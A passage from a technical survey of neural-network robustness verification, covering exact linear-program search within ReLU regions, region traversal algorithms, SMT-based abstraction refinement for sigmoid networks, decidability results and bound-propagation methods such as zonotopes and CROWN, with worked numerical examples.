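Mądry and colleagues made a more ambitious argument for relying on gradient attacks. Cryptographers require a code to resist only adversaries with realistic resources. By analogy, a network that withstands PGD would be secure against any adversary who has only gradients to work with, and a counterexample that no practical method can find might do little harm. But withstanding the methods people have tried doesn't show that a network would withstand every method an adversary could try. The defences broken in 2018 had withstood the gradient attacks then in use. The analogy also doesn't help someone who needs to know that a property holds without exception, for instance because the network controls a machine and nobody is attacking it.

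In practice, verifiers use both approaches. NNV, for example, first runs a fixed number of simulations in search of a counterexample, and starts its slower proof methods only if it finds none. Attacks can also shorten an exact search. When Carlini and colleagues looked for the closest misclassified picture, they started from the one their attack had found, because each call to Reluplex took a lot of computation and a closer starting point meant fewer calls. From a distance of 0.042, about six halvings were enough to reach their precision of 0.001.

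## Solving exactly inside one linear piece of the network

A gradient attack can step over misclassified inputs because it has no reliable way to set the length of its steps. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) replaced the steps with an exact calculation. The method fixes every ReLU in the state it has at the original picture, which makes the network linear. A standard solver then searches the linear piece around the picture, which is the set of inputs that leave all these states unchanged, and finds the nearest input with another label.

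### Writing the network as constraints

The quantity they wanted is ρ, the ℓ∞ distance from a picture x₀ to the nearest input with a different label. To compute it, they give each neuron's output a variable and list the conditions that the variables must satisfy. A layer's weighted sums become equations. A ReLU with input u and output v becomes

(u < 0 and v = 0) or (u ≥ 0 and v = u).

The last group of conditions requires the score of a chosen label l to be at least as high as every other score. Bastani and colleagues prove that the network gives x the label l exactly when some set of values satisfies all the conditions. The true ρ is therefore the smallest distance at which the conditions can be satisfied for any wrong label, and a method that computed it would have a discovery guarantee.

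This is hard because each ReLU adds linear conditions joined by "or", which generally do not describe a convex set. If all the conditions were joined by "and", the set would be convex and a linear programming solver could find the best point in it efficiently. A network with 100 ReLUs has 2¹⁰⁰ ways of choosing one side of every "or".

### Keeping one side of every "or"

Bastani and colleagues run the network on x₀, note which ReLUs are on, and keep only the matching side of each "or". This leaves a linear program:

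minimise ε subject to

- |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i
- u ≤ 0 and v = 0 for every ReLU that is off at x₀
- u ≥ 0 and v = u for every ReLU that is on at x₀
- score of l ≥ score of every other class

together with the equations for the weighted sums. (The formula printed in the paper swaps the two outputs v, evidently by mistake.)

Any solution also satisfies the original constraints, so the network assigns that input the label l or ties l with another label. But dropping the other side of each "or" removes inputs from the search. The method is therefore an under-approximation, and the distance it finds can be too large but never too small.

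To save time, the method also searches the piece for only one wrong label, the one with the second-highest score at x₀. Suppose a picture scores 3.1 for "automobile", 2.4 for "truck" and 1.6 for "ship". If each unit of change brings the truck score 0.01 closer to the automobile score and the ship score 0.1 closer, "ship" takes the lead after 15 units, while "truck", the only label the method tries, would need 70.

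Another shortcut does not reduce accuracy. The solver starts with the equations alone. If its solution also satisfies all the inequalities, it is the best solution to the full problem, since adding conditions cannot lower the minimum. Otherwise, the program adds the inequalities that the solution violates and solves again. This cut the time per handwritten digit from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

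### Frequency and severity

Bastani and colleagues summarise the distances for a whole set of pictures in two numbers. Adversarial frequency is the share of pictures whose label changes within a chosen limit ε, and adversarial severity is the average distance for those pictures alone:

frequency = P[ρ ≤ ε]

severity = E[ρ | ρ ≤ ε]

A low severity is bad, because it means that the changes of label lie close to the original pictures.

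Overestimating ρ can only lower the measured frequency, so that frequency is a lower bound on the true one. The measured severity can be too high or too low. Suppose two pictures have true ρ values of 5 and 15, and the method returns 5 and 25. With a limit of 20, the second picture drops out of the average, and the measured severity is 5 instead of 10.

### What the measurements showed about earlier estimates

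Researchers at the time often trained a network on adversarial examples from one attack and then measured its robustness with the same attack. Bastani and colleagues suspected that such networks had learned to resist that attack but few others. They tested this on LeNet, a digit classifier with 99.08% accuracy, by comparing their linear program with Szegedy's L-BFGS attack, with changes limited to 20 brightness steps out of 255.

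| Network | Frequency found by L-BFGS | Frequency found by linear program |
|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| After two rounds of training on L-BFGS examples | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| After two rounds of training on the linear program's examples | 1.12% | 5.03% |

On the original network, the linear program found a change of label for about 715 of the 10,000 test pictures, L-BFGS for about 132, and the fast gradient sign method for one. L-BFGS therefore missed at least 580, though it had a slight handicap because its examples counted only if the new label led by 0.15. Training the network on examples found by L-BFGS reduced the number of vulnerable pictures by a quarter when measured with L-BFGS, but by less than 3% when measured with the linear program.

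The linear program also worked on a 23-layer CIFAR-10 network with 91.31% accuracy, taking 10 to 15 seconds per picture. The measured frequency was 61.5%, and the severity was 2.82 brightness steps. Retraining lowered the frequency only to 59.6%.

These results are good evidence that the earlier estimates were too optimistic. They are weaker evidence that the linear program's estimates are close to the true distance, because they were compared only with attacks, which also overestimate it.

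### Why the dent escapes

In the example network, only the first ReLU is on at x = 0.5, and the next switches on at 0.70. The linear piece runs from 0 to 0.70, and the margin on it is 0.8 + 0.4x, which is at least 0.8. A misclassification would need x below −2, which is outside the piece, so the linear program has no solution and the method finds no misclassified input at any distance. The nearest misclassified input is actually at x = 0.7365, 0.2365 away. The safe twin produces the same linear program.

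If the search starts at 0.72 instead, the linear piece runs from 0.70 to 0.75, and the solver goes straight to 0.7365, which the gradient sign step from the same point jumped over. But the solver succeeds only from starting points between 0.70 and 0.80, a tenth of the region, whereas PGD with short steps succeeds from three tenths of it.

### Is the first piece the right place to look?

Bastani and colleagues justify the restriction with Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that adversarial examples arise because networks behave too linearly. If so, adversarial examples should be most likely to occur in the set where the network is exactly linear.

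The argument conflates near linearity over a long distance with exact linearity within one piece. A network can stay nearly linear while many of its ReLUs switch, each changing the slope a little, but a piece ends at the first switch, however little the slope changes. Adding a fifth ReLU to the example network, with a threshold of 0.73 and an output weight of zero, leaves the margin the same everywhere. But the piece around 0.72 now ends at 0.73, where the margin is still 0.19, so the linear program no longer finds the misclassification at 0.7365.

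This also makes the training result harder to interpret. A network could score better on the linear program's measure because its misclassified inputs had moved further away, or because its linear pieces had shrunk and no longer contained them. LeNet's frequency also fell slightly when measured with L-BFGS, so shrinking pieces probably don't explain all of the improvement.

### Crossing into the neighbouring pieces

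*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) uses the boundary of the piece to tell when the answer from that piece is final. If the nearest misclassified input in the piece is closer than the nearest boundary, no other piece can contain a closer one. Otherwise, the distance to that boundary is a lower bound on ρ, and the search crosses the boundary by switching the ReLU that defines it and computing the linear function on the other side.

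On the example network, the nearest boundary to 0.5 is at 0.70, which proves that every input within 0.20 is safe. The search then crosses into one more piece and finds the misclassification at distance 0.2365. This is the true minimum because the next boundary is at distance 0.25. On the safe twin, the search must check all four pieces in the region to rule out a misclassification. Croce and colleagues stop after at most five neighbouring pieces, so they can still miss a more distant counterexample.

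*Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) removed that limit with an algorithm called GeoCert. GeoCert keeps a list of all the boundaries it has found, sorted by distance from x₀, and always crosses the nearest. When the nearest entry is a point where the label changes, its distance is exactly ρ. In the basic version, GeoCert must examine every piece that comes within ρ of x₀.

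GeoCert found exact distances for two small networks that tell the digit 1 from the digit 7, averaging 1.3 seconds per picture on a network with 70 hidden neurons and 4.0 seconds on one with 40. A mixed-integer solver, which splits cases instead of moving from one linear piece to the next, found the same distances in 0.9 and 0.7 seconds. On a network with three layers of 20 neurons, neither method finished within five minutes. By then GeoCert had proven larger lower limits on the distance, but the solver had tested only the distances 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on.

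When the region to check has a fixed size, the search can visit its pieces in any order as long as it reaches them all. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) describes a search that starts from one piece, reverses one of its inequalities at a time, and uses a linear program to test whether any input satisfies the new set. If one does, the search has found a neighbouring piece and adds it to a queue. The paper proves that this procedure covers the region. If the search missed a piece, a path to it from a visited piece would have a first crossing into a missed piece, and the search would have made that crossing itself.

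*DISCO Verification* (Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues, 2021) builds the same list of linear pieces without walking from one piece to the next. It goes through the network neuron by neuron, checks whether each ReLU can be on and whether it can be off, and splits the problem when both are possible. Once the list is complete, it can be used to check any number of properties. Solving a linear program for every wrong class in every piece gives a complete verifier, which is guaranteed to find a misclassification if one exists, whereas searching a single piece is not.

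### How many pieces there are

With d inputs and one layer of m ReLUs, the number of pieces in the whole input space is at most

1 + m + C(m, 2) + … + C(m, d),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the m ReLUs. For two inputs and 20 ReLUs the formula gives 211, far below the 2²⁰, or about a million, conceivable on-off patterns. Xu and colleagues counted 91 pieces inside a square for a trained network of that size.

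More inputs or layers raise the number quickly. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, counted every piece of small trained networks with 16 neurons per layer and found these averages:

| Hidden layers | 4 inputs | 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,517 | 6,885 |
| 2 | 42,243 | 269,000 |
| 3 | 223,000 | 1.78 million |
| 4 | 624,000 | 5.03 million |

They also proved that a piece has on average at most 2d neighbours, however wide or deep the network is. In the networks with 5 million pieces, any piece could be reached from any other by crossing at most about 71 boundaries. Any counterexample is therefore never many crossings away, but the search has no information about which crossings lead to it.

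Image classifiers usually have more inputs than the table covers. When d is at least m, the formula gives 2ᵐ, so a single layer of 100 ReLUs can divide the space of 784-pixel digits into about 10³⁰ pieces. The running time that *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives for listing all the pieces has an exponent equal to the number of inputs times the number of hidden layers.

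Searching a small region is easier because only the ReLUs that can switch inside it divide it into pieces. Gaines and Bi searched the whole input space of a house-price network with 8 inputs and 128 neurons, and stopped after 8 million pieces without finishing. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) searched a bounded domain of a lunar-lander control network with the same numbers of inputs and neurons, and found only 734 pieces. The two networks were trained differently, so the size of the domain may not explain the whole difference.

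### Visiting every piece in 2025 and 2026

Hyperlyve, published in November 2026, divides the input space layer by layer. Each layer can subdivide the pieces from the previous one independently, so many processors can work at once without communicating. It listed the 39,835 pieces of a 300-neuron aircraft collision-avoidance network in 8 seconds, while two earlier tools took 350 and 1,212 seconds. Its largest case, with 8 inputs and 512 neurons, had 6,370,164 pieces and took just under 16 minutes.

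Yarbrough and colleagues built Hyperlyve to check Lyapunov functions, which prove that a physical system settles into a resting state. Although it wasn't built for classifiers, one of their tests resembles the search for a small dent. A candidate function for a two-jointed robot arm violated the required conditions in only one piece. Hyperlyve found the violation in 13 seconds. α,β-CROWN, which bounds the whole domain and splits it where necessary, took 53 minutes, and Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 verification competition, had not found it after an hour. When there are few inputs, visiting every piece can find a rare violation faster. The systems in these tests had at most ten inputs, whereas an image of a handwritten digit has 784.

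A search can save work by visiting only the relevant pieces. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) deals with networks whose output should separate a system's safe states from its unsafe ones. Its algorithm takes one known point on each side, shortens the line between them until it finds a piece on the dividing surface, and then spreads to neighbouring pieces on that surface. Using this shortcut on a classifier would require a misclassified input to start from, which is what the search is supposed to find.

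## Approximating the sigmoid for a logic solver

Bastani and colleagues made a network linear by keeping only one side of every "or". A logic solver keeps both sides and searches through the combinations. Two researchers had applied one to a neural network six years earlier, but their network used sigmoids, which have no linear pieces to search. They approximated the curve with a cruder shape that the solver could handle. Later researchers used solvers that calculate with the exponential function directly.

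### How a logic solver works

An SMT solver takes a logical formula containing arithmetic and either finds values that satisfy it or proves that none exist. Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, explain the usual design with a small formula:

x ≥ y and (y > 0 or x > 0) and y ≤ 0

The solver first treats each comparison as either true or false, ignoring the arithmetic. It picks a combination that satisfies the logic, here x ≥ y true, y > 0 false and x > 0 true. A second program then looks for numbers that fit, such as x = 1 and y = 0. If there are none, the second program reports which comparisons conflict, and the solver avoids that combination from then on.

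If the formula describes the network, the region and the violation, any solution is a counterexample, and proving that no solution exists proves the network is safe.

### Boxes around the curve

*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2010) studies networks with one hidden layer of sigmoids and a single output. The goal is to prove that the output stays between two limits for every input in a box.

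*Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”*, a 2016 blog post, raised two doubts about this goal. It was unclear how the method would apply to classifiers, and an output can be kept within limits simply by clipping it. Using the margin resolves both. The margin is a single number, so proving that it never falls below zero is the same kind of problem as proving that an output stays within limits. Clipping a negative margin to zero would only hide the misclassification.

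The approximation relies on the sigmoid's steepest slope, which is 1/4 and occurs at zero. Over a distance p, the curve can therefore rise by at most p/4:

0 ≤ σ(u + p) − σ(u) ≤ p/4

Pulina and Tacchella divide the horizontal axis into intervals of width p. In the interval that starts at u₀, they let the neuron output anything from σ(u₀) to σ(u₀) + p/4. These ranges form a staircase of boxes with the real sigmoid running through them. A single box covers each end of the axis, where the sigmoid is nearly flat.

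Their tool, NeVer, then runs a loop:

1. Build the abstract network, with boxes of width p in place of the sigmoids.
2. Ask the solver HySAT whether any input lets the abstract network violate the property.
3. If there is none, answer "safe" and stop.
4. If HySAT returns one, run the real network on it. If the real network also violates the property, answer "unsafe" and stop.
5. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious. Make p smaller and start again.

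This loop is a variant of counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a standard technique for verifying software. Normally, the spurious counterexample determines which part of the approximation to improve. NeVer instead shrinks all the boxes by the same factor whatever the counterexample was, so Pulina and Tacchella call their loop counterexample-triggered.

### One refinement by hand

Suppose a network has one sigmoid and the margin m(x) = 0.8 − σ(x) on the region from 0 to 1.2. The real margin is lowest at x = 1.2, where it is 0.8 − 0.769 = 0.031, so the region is safe.

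With p = 0.5, the last box starts at 1, where the sigmoid is 0.731. The box allows outputs up to 0.731 + 0.125 = 0.856, so the abstract margin can fall to −0.056. Suppose HySAT returns the interval from 1 to 1.2. NeVer runs the real network at the midpoint, 1.1, and gets a margin of 0.050, so the counterexample is spurious. Halving p to 0.25 lowers the highest allowed output to 0.731 + 0.0625 = 0.794. The abstract margin is now at least 0.006, so the loop ends with "safe".

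This verdict holds for the real network because every real sigmoid output lies inside its box. The abstract network can therefore produce any output the real one can, so if the abstract network cannot violate the property, neither can the real one. But the abstract network also allows outputs that no real input produces, so it may violate the property even when the real network cannot. The −0.056 came from pairing an input near 1 with an output that the sigmoid does not reach until its input is about 1.8.

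### When the loop does not end

If the margin is 0.5 − σ(x) on the region from −1 to 0, its lowest value is zero, at x = 0, so no input is misclassified. But the box that starts at 0 allows outputs up to 0.5 + p/4, which gives an abstract margin of −p/4. This is negative for every p, so the loop finds a spurious counterexample in every round and never stops.

The loop can also fail when there is a real counterexample. Change the constant in the first example from 0.8 to 0.765, so that the network misclassifies every input from about 1.180 to 1.2. Suppose again that HySAT returns a whole box, or as much of it as lies in the region:

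| Box width p | Interval returned | Midpoint | Real margin at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.015 |
| 0.25 | 1 to 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.015 |
| 0.125 | 1.125 to 1.2 | 1.1625 | 0.003 |
| 0.0625 | 1.1875 to 1.2 | 1.19375 | −0.002 |

In the first three rounds the interval contains misclassified inputs, but NeVer tests only the midpoint and treats the counterexample as spurious. In the fourth round HySAT could also have returned the neighbouring box, from 1.125 to 1.1875, whose midpoint is classified correctly.

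Smaller boxes don't remove this problem. Inputs just below 1.180 have a real margin close to zero, so boxes of any width are loose enough for the abstract margin to be negative there. The solver can return one of these inputs on every iteration of the loop. The method is sound because it never classifies this region as safe, but it isn't guaranteed to find a misclassification.

### The robot arm

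Pulina and Tacchella tested NeVer on a network that predicts the position of an industrial robot's hand along one axis from the angles of the robot's six joints. They trained the network on 141 simulated positions, all within 0.35 metres of the centre, and asked how far from the centre its predictions could go.

| Permitted range (metres) | Answer | Rounds | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
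| ±0.350 | unsafe | 8 | 1.95 |
| ±0.450 | unsafe | 9 | 3.15 |
| ±0.550 | unsafe | 12 | 6.87 |
| ±0.575 | safe | 11 | 6.16 |
| ±0.600 | safe | 1 | 0.79 |
| ±0.650 | safe | 1 | 0.80 |

Each "unsafe" result comes with an input for which the real network's output is out of range. The network can therefore predict a position more than 0.55 metres out, although its average error was about 0.024 metres. The first box width was good enough for the two widest ranges, but the ranges closest to the network's true limit needed the most refinement.

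Pulina and Tacchella's network was tiny. They describe six inputs, three hidden neurons and one output, so only four neurons compute anything, although Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, and Huang and colleagues both count six neurons.

Even on a network this size, small boxes made solving slow. For the range ±0.650, HySAT took 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05, and almost 27 hours with p = 0.005. Each neuron's box adds slack of up to p/4 times its output weight, so proving a region safe when its lowest margin is 0.001 can require boxes only a few thousandths wide. On a larger network, the loop could run for an impractically long time on a narrowly safe region.

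Pulina and Tacchella used the spurious counterexamples to retrain the network. The first one from the ±0.575 check was an input for which the network predicted 0.484 metres and the simulator gave 0.17. After they added it to the training set with the correct position and retrained, NeVer could prove a range of ±0.40. A second addition reduced this to ±0.355. When they added a random input instead of the first counterexample, ten retrained networks had provable ranges from ±0.47 to ±0.60. But these proofs apply only to the retrained networks, so the method repairs a network without helping to verify the original.

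NeVer's successor, which Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2024), in *NeVer2*, describe, offers several algorithms that trade completeness against computing time.

### Merging neurons

Later work applied abstraction refinement to the size of the network instead of the shape of its activation function. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes how to replace a network with a smaller one that over-approximates it, verify the smaller one, and refine it if verification produces a counterexample that does not hold for the original network.

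Suppose the margin is 1 − ReLU(2x) − ReLU(3x) for x from 0 to 0.18. Its lowest value, at x = 0.18, is 1 − 0.36 − 0.54 = 0.10. Merging the two neurons into one by giving both the larger weight changes the margin to 1 − 2 ReLU(3x). This is never above the real margin, so a proof for the merged network also holds for the original. But at x = 0.18 the merged margin is −0.08, which is a spurious counterexample, so the refinement has to split the neurons again.

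Splitting neurons must eventually end because a network has a finite number of them, whereas NeVer's boxes can shrink forever. In the worst case, the refinement restores the original network, which the underlying solver then checks. If that solver is sound and complete, so is the whole procedure.

In *Abstraction and Refinement*, Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) choose each refinement to rule out the spurious counterexample just found. Their method reduced the verification time of two existing solvers, Marabou by up to 86.3% and Planet by up to 78.0%. The gain depends on how far the method can shrink a network before the proof fails.

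### Balancing a pole for a fixed number of steps

Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, kept the sigmoid exact and addressed the harder question of whether a system for balancing a pole on a moving cart can ever reach an unsafe state. The cart moves along a rail with the pole on top. Every 20 milliseconds, a sigmoid network with two hidden layers takes the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed as inputs, and outputs a force.

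They used bounded model checking, which writes out one copy of the system for each time step. If s₀ is the starting state, N the network and F the physics of one step, the formula contains

s₁ = F(s₀, N(s₀)), s₂ = F(s₁, N(s₁)), …, sₖ = F(sₖ₋₁, N(sₖ₋₁))

and asks for a permitted s₀ that leads to an unsafe sₖ.

Their solver, iSAT3, is a successor to HySAT and accepts exponentials and cosines. It stores an interval for each variable and uses each equation to narrow the intervals. Given h = x + y, with h between 1 and 9, x between 1 and 3, and y between 4 and 10, the sum must be at least 5, so h lies between 5 and 9. Since h is at most 9 and x is at least 1, y is at most 8. When narrowing stalls, iSAT3 splits an interval in two and tries one part. If an interval becomes empty, that part has no solution and the solver goes back to another.

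Splitting intervals could go on forever, so iSAT3 does not split them below a minimum width, and it ignores reductions that are too small. It may therefore end with a "candidate solution", a box in which each equation has a solution, though perhaps not the same one. For example, y = x and y = x + 0.001 each have solutions with both variables between 0 and 0.01, but no pair of values satisfies both. Narrowing would cut off only 0.001 at a time. If the solver is set to ignore steps that small and cannot split further, it returns the box, which is neither a counterexample nor a proof that none exists.

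With everything written as basic equations, the solver took 2 seconds to check a simple property over one step, 95 seconds over two and 660 seconds over three, and it exceeded the 15-minute limit at four. Scheibler and colleagues then added special operations that treat the network and the physics as single functions, which cut the time to 0.4 seconds for three steps and let the solver check 500 steps in 75 seconds. Another property required reasoning backwards from unsafe states, which is closer to searching for a misclassified input. The longest run they report for that property covers ten steps, or a fifth of a second of balancing.

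Scheibler and colleagues concluded that the method could still handle only short periods and very basic properties. Ehlers writes that the network had 26 nodes and that the problem was already challenging at that size.

A bounded check also misses anything that happens after its last step, so a correct proof for ten steps does not rule out the pole falling at step 11. No general method can remove this limit. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that no algorithm can always decide whether a ReLU network applied repeatedly to its own output will ever reach a given set of states, even if the network has only four neurons per layer. An image classifier runs only once per picture, so this obstacle does not affect it.

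### A built-in sigmoid

*Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT* (Grundt, Jurj and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways to give a sigmoid to a solver of the same family. The first used boxes of width 0.5, much like those of Pulina and Tacchella. The second built the sigmoid from the solver's exponential function. The third added the sigmoid to the solver as a built-in operation, whose input and output bounds are easy to compute because the curve always rises. For example, an input between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 0.731, and an output of at least 0.6 requires an input of at least 0.405.

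Grundt and colleagues tested 16 networks that advise a train when to make an emergency stop, with four questions for each and a limit of four hours. Of the 64 runs for each encoding, the solver finished 36 with the built-in sigmoid, 32 with the exponential and 26 with the boxes. In one scenario, it proved two networks safe with each of the two exact encodings and none with the boxes. Grundt and colleagues suspect that the boxes add too many cases to the logical part of the search. They tested only one box width, without a refinement loop, but Pulina and Tacchella's timings suggest that narrower boxes would have taken even longer.

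On handwritten digits, the choice of encoding hardly mattered. The test covered 360 queries on two networks, with 588 and 1,176 hidden neurons, each checking whether a picture could receive a particular wrong label. With the built-in sigmoid, the solver ruled out the wrong label in 119 queries and ran out of time on the other 241. It found no counterexamples, so the test does not show how many of the 241 had one.

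### Can an exact method exist?

A minimum width would be necessary even with faster computers. A ReLU network involves only linear conditions and a finite number of cases, so an exact solver can always finish in principle, even though the problem is NP-complete. But the sigmoid contains the exponential function, and mathematicians do not know whether an algorithm can decide every statement that combines the exponential with ordinary arithmetic, a question Alfred Tarski raised in the 1950s.

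One hidden layer is manageable under certain conditions, as Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, proved. Consider the neuron σ(2x + b). With t = eˣ, its output becomes

t² / (t² + e⁻ᵇ)

which has no exponential of a variable left in it. Tarski had already found an algorithm for statements about polynomials. A second hidden layer defeats the substitution, because the output of the first layer then appears in an exponent.

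The proof also requires numbers such as eᵇ to be rational. This rules out an ordinary stored bias of 0.5, because eᵇ is irrational for every rational b except zero, although some values arbitrarily close to 0.5 do qualify. For deeper networks, Ivanov and colleagues showed that an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about exponentials, is true.

Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, showed that the connection runs both ways. If an algorithm could verify every network built from ReLUs, sigmoids, the similar function tanh, and NLReLU, which is ln(ReLU(x) + 1), it would also answer Tarski's question. The central step combines the activation functions to produce a logarithm. For x between 0 and 1,

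σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x

and with logarithms one can express multiplication, because ln(ab) = ln a + ln b. The proof needs NLReLU, which few networks use, so it leaves open whether networks with only sigmoids are equally hard. Isac and colleagues knew of no algorithm guaranteed to finish with a correct answer for smooth networks. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) still lists Tarski's question as open, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the exact complexity of sigmoid, tanh and GELU networks as an active research question.

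Adding a search through ever finer sets of points to Pulina and Tacchella's loop would guarantee that it eventually finds a misclassification in a box-shaped region if one exists, though with no limit on how long this might take. If the lowest margin in the region is below zero, the point search must eventually hit a misclassified input, as it does on the example network, provided that it calculates with enough digits. If the lowest margin is above zero, bounds on ever smaller parts of the region must eventually prove it. Running both searches side by side settles every case except a lowest margin of exactly zero, for which both run forever.

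### Accepting a tolerance

The usual way around the remaining case is to accept a small error δ. The verifier must answer "yes" if some input has a margin of δ or less, and "no" if every margin is above 2δ. If the smallest margin is between δ and 2δ, either answer is acceptable. Bournez and colleagues proved that this version of the problem is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh, GELU and most other common smooth functions, even with only six neurons per layer. Verifying smooth networks with this tolerance is therefore in the same complexity class as verifying ReLU networks.

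A "no" still proves that the region is safe, because the lowest margin must be above δ. But a "yes" does not prove that the region contains a misclassified input. With δ = 0.01, the answer is "yes" both when the lowest margin is −0.001, which means some input is misclassified, and when it is 0.001, which means none is.

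## Bounding every output in the region at once

Pulina and Tacchella enclosed each sigmoid in boxes, but their solver still had to search the combinations of boxes. Most verifiers after the 2016 objection skip that search. They compute only a lower bound on the margin, usually in a few passes through the network, and return "unknown" when that bound is negative.

Computer scientists call the technique abstract interpretation. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) divides it into three tasks: enclose the region in a shape that is easy to store, carry the shape through the network, and check the result against the property. If S is the shape that enters a layer f, and f# is the simplified version of that layer, soundness requires

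f(S) ⊆ f#(S)

so that the new shape contains every output the real layer can produce. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) states the same condition. It puts no limit on how much else the shape may contain.

### What a verifier allows one ReLU to do

Suppose the input u of a ReLU lies between l and h. If h is at most zero, the output v is always zero, and if l is at least zero, v always equals u. A ReLU is unstable if l is negative and h is positive, so it can be off for some inputs and on for others. The common methods differ in the limits they put on an unstable ReLU. Let λ = h/(h − l), the slope of the line joining the ends of the ReLU's graph between l and h.

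| Method | Lower limit on v | Upper limit on v |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 | h |
| Zonotope (DeepZ) | λu | λ(u − l) |
| DeepPoly, CROWN | αu, with α = 0 or 1 | λ(u − l) |
| α-CROWN | αu, with α tuned between 0 and 1 | λ(u − l) |
| Triangle | the larger of 0 and u | λ(u − l) |

In the example network, the ReLU that switches at 0.70 has an input between −0.70 and 0.30, so λ = 0.3 and the sloping upper limit is 0.3x. The ReLUs that switch at 0.75 and 0.80 have upper limits of 0.25x and 0.2x. The remaining ReLU is on throughout the region.

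### Intervals and zonotopes

Interval arithmetic keeps only a lowest and a highest value for every number in the network. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, it pairs each positive weight with the lowest value of its input and each negative weight with the highest. The example network's margin is therefore at least

0.8 + 0.4 × 0 − 30 × 0.3 + 60 × 0 − 30 × 0.2 = −14.2

and the safe twin's is at least 0.8 − 6 − 4 = −9.2. The true minimums are −0.4 and 0.1. No input comes near the interval bounds, because the outputs 0.3 and 0.2 require x = 1, while the term with weight 60 is zero only up to x = 0.75. The calculation allows each ReLU its own value of x.

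A zonotope keeps track of the shared x. It writes every quantity as a centre plus a weighted sum of error terms, each between −1 and 1, as *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) defines it. Quantities with an error term in common rise and fall together. Linear layers introduce no error, and every unstable ReLU adds one new error term, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates. For the example network the result is

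m = 0.725 + 0.4x − 3.15e₁ + 5.625e₂ − 2.4e₃

which is lowest at x = 0, where it can reach −10.45. The slope of 0.4 is right everywhere outside the dent, so nearly all the looseness comes from the error terms. The largest belongs to the ReLU that switches at 0.75. Its lower limit at x = 0 is 0.25 × (−0.75) = −0.1875, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number, and the weight of 60 turns this into a loss of 11.25. The same calculation gives −6.7 for the safe twin.

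### The triangle and the backward pass

The triangle relaxation, which Ehlers proposed in 2017, is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and h. All its limits are linear, so a linear programming solver can find the lowest margin they allow. For the example network, the solver minimises

0.8 + 0.4x − 9x + 60 max(0, x − 0.75) − 6x

This falls with a slope of −14.6 until x = 0.75, where it reaches its minimum of −10.15, and then rises. For the safe twin, the minimum is −6.4, also at x = 0.75.

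DeepPoly and CROWN get by without a solver because they keep just one line below each ReLU and one above. They start from the margin and replace each neuron by whichever line makes the margin lower, one layer at a time, until only the network's input remains. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) calls this back-substitution. It ends with a linear function A·x + b that never exceeds the margin. Over an ℓ∞ region with centre x₀ and radius ε, the lowest value of that function is

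A·x₀ − ε‖A‖₁ + b

where ‖A‖₁ adds up the sizes of the coefficients.

Both methods set the lower line's slope α to keep the area between the line and the ReLU small, so α = 0 when l is further from zero than h. For the ReLU that switches at 0.75, l is −0.75 and h is 0.25, so α = 0. The example network's margin is then at least 0.8 − 14.6x, which is −13.8 at x = 1. α-CROWN starts from such a bound and adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent. At α = 0.243 the bound rises to −10.15, which matches the triangle's bound.

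| Method | Example network | Safe twin | Input where the simplified margin is lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −14.2 | −9.2 | none |
| DeepPoly, CROWN | −13.8 | −8.8 | x = 1 |
| Zonotope | −10.45 | −6.7 | x = 0 |
| α-CROWN, best slope | −10.15 | −6.4 | all equal |
| Triangle | −10.15 | −6.4 | x = 0.75 |
| True minimum | −0.4 | 0.1 | x = 0.75 |

Every bound in the table is negative for both networks, so the bounds don't show which network has a misclassification. The inputs in the last column don't reliably show this either. Both real networks classify x = 0 and x = 1 correctly. At x = 0.75, the real margin is −0.4 in the example network, which makes the input a real counterexample, but 0.1 in the safe twin, where the counterexample is spurious. The triangle finds the real counterexample because its lower limit for one ReLU bends exactly at the bottom of the dent. In a deeper network,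 the solver can return a correctly classified input even when a misclassified one lies elsewhere in the region.

Zonotopes beat CROWN on this example, but CROWN usually does better. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, report that CROWN and DeepPoly verify more than the zonotope method DeepZ. They can also take longer. In one test with 750,000 queries on a digit classifier, *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) found DeepPoly about 8 times slower than DeepZ and 9.5 times slower than intervals.

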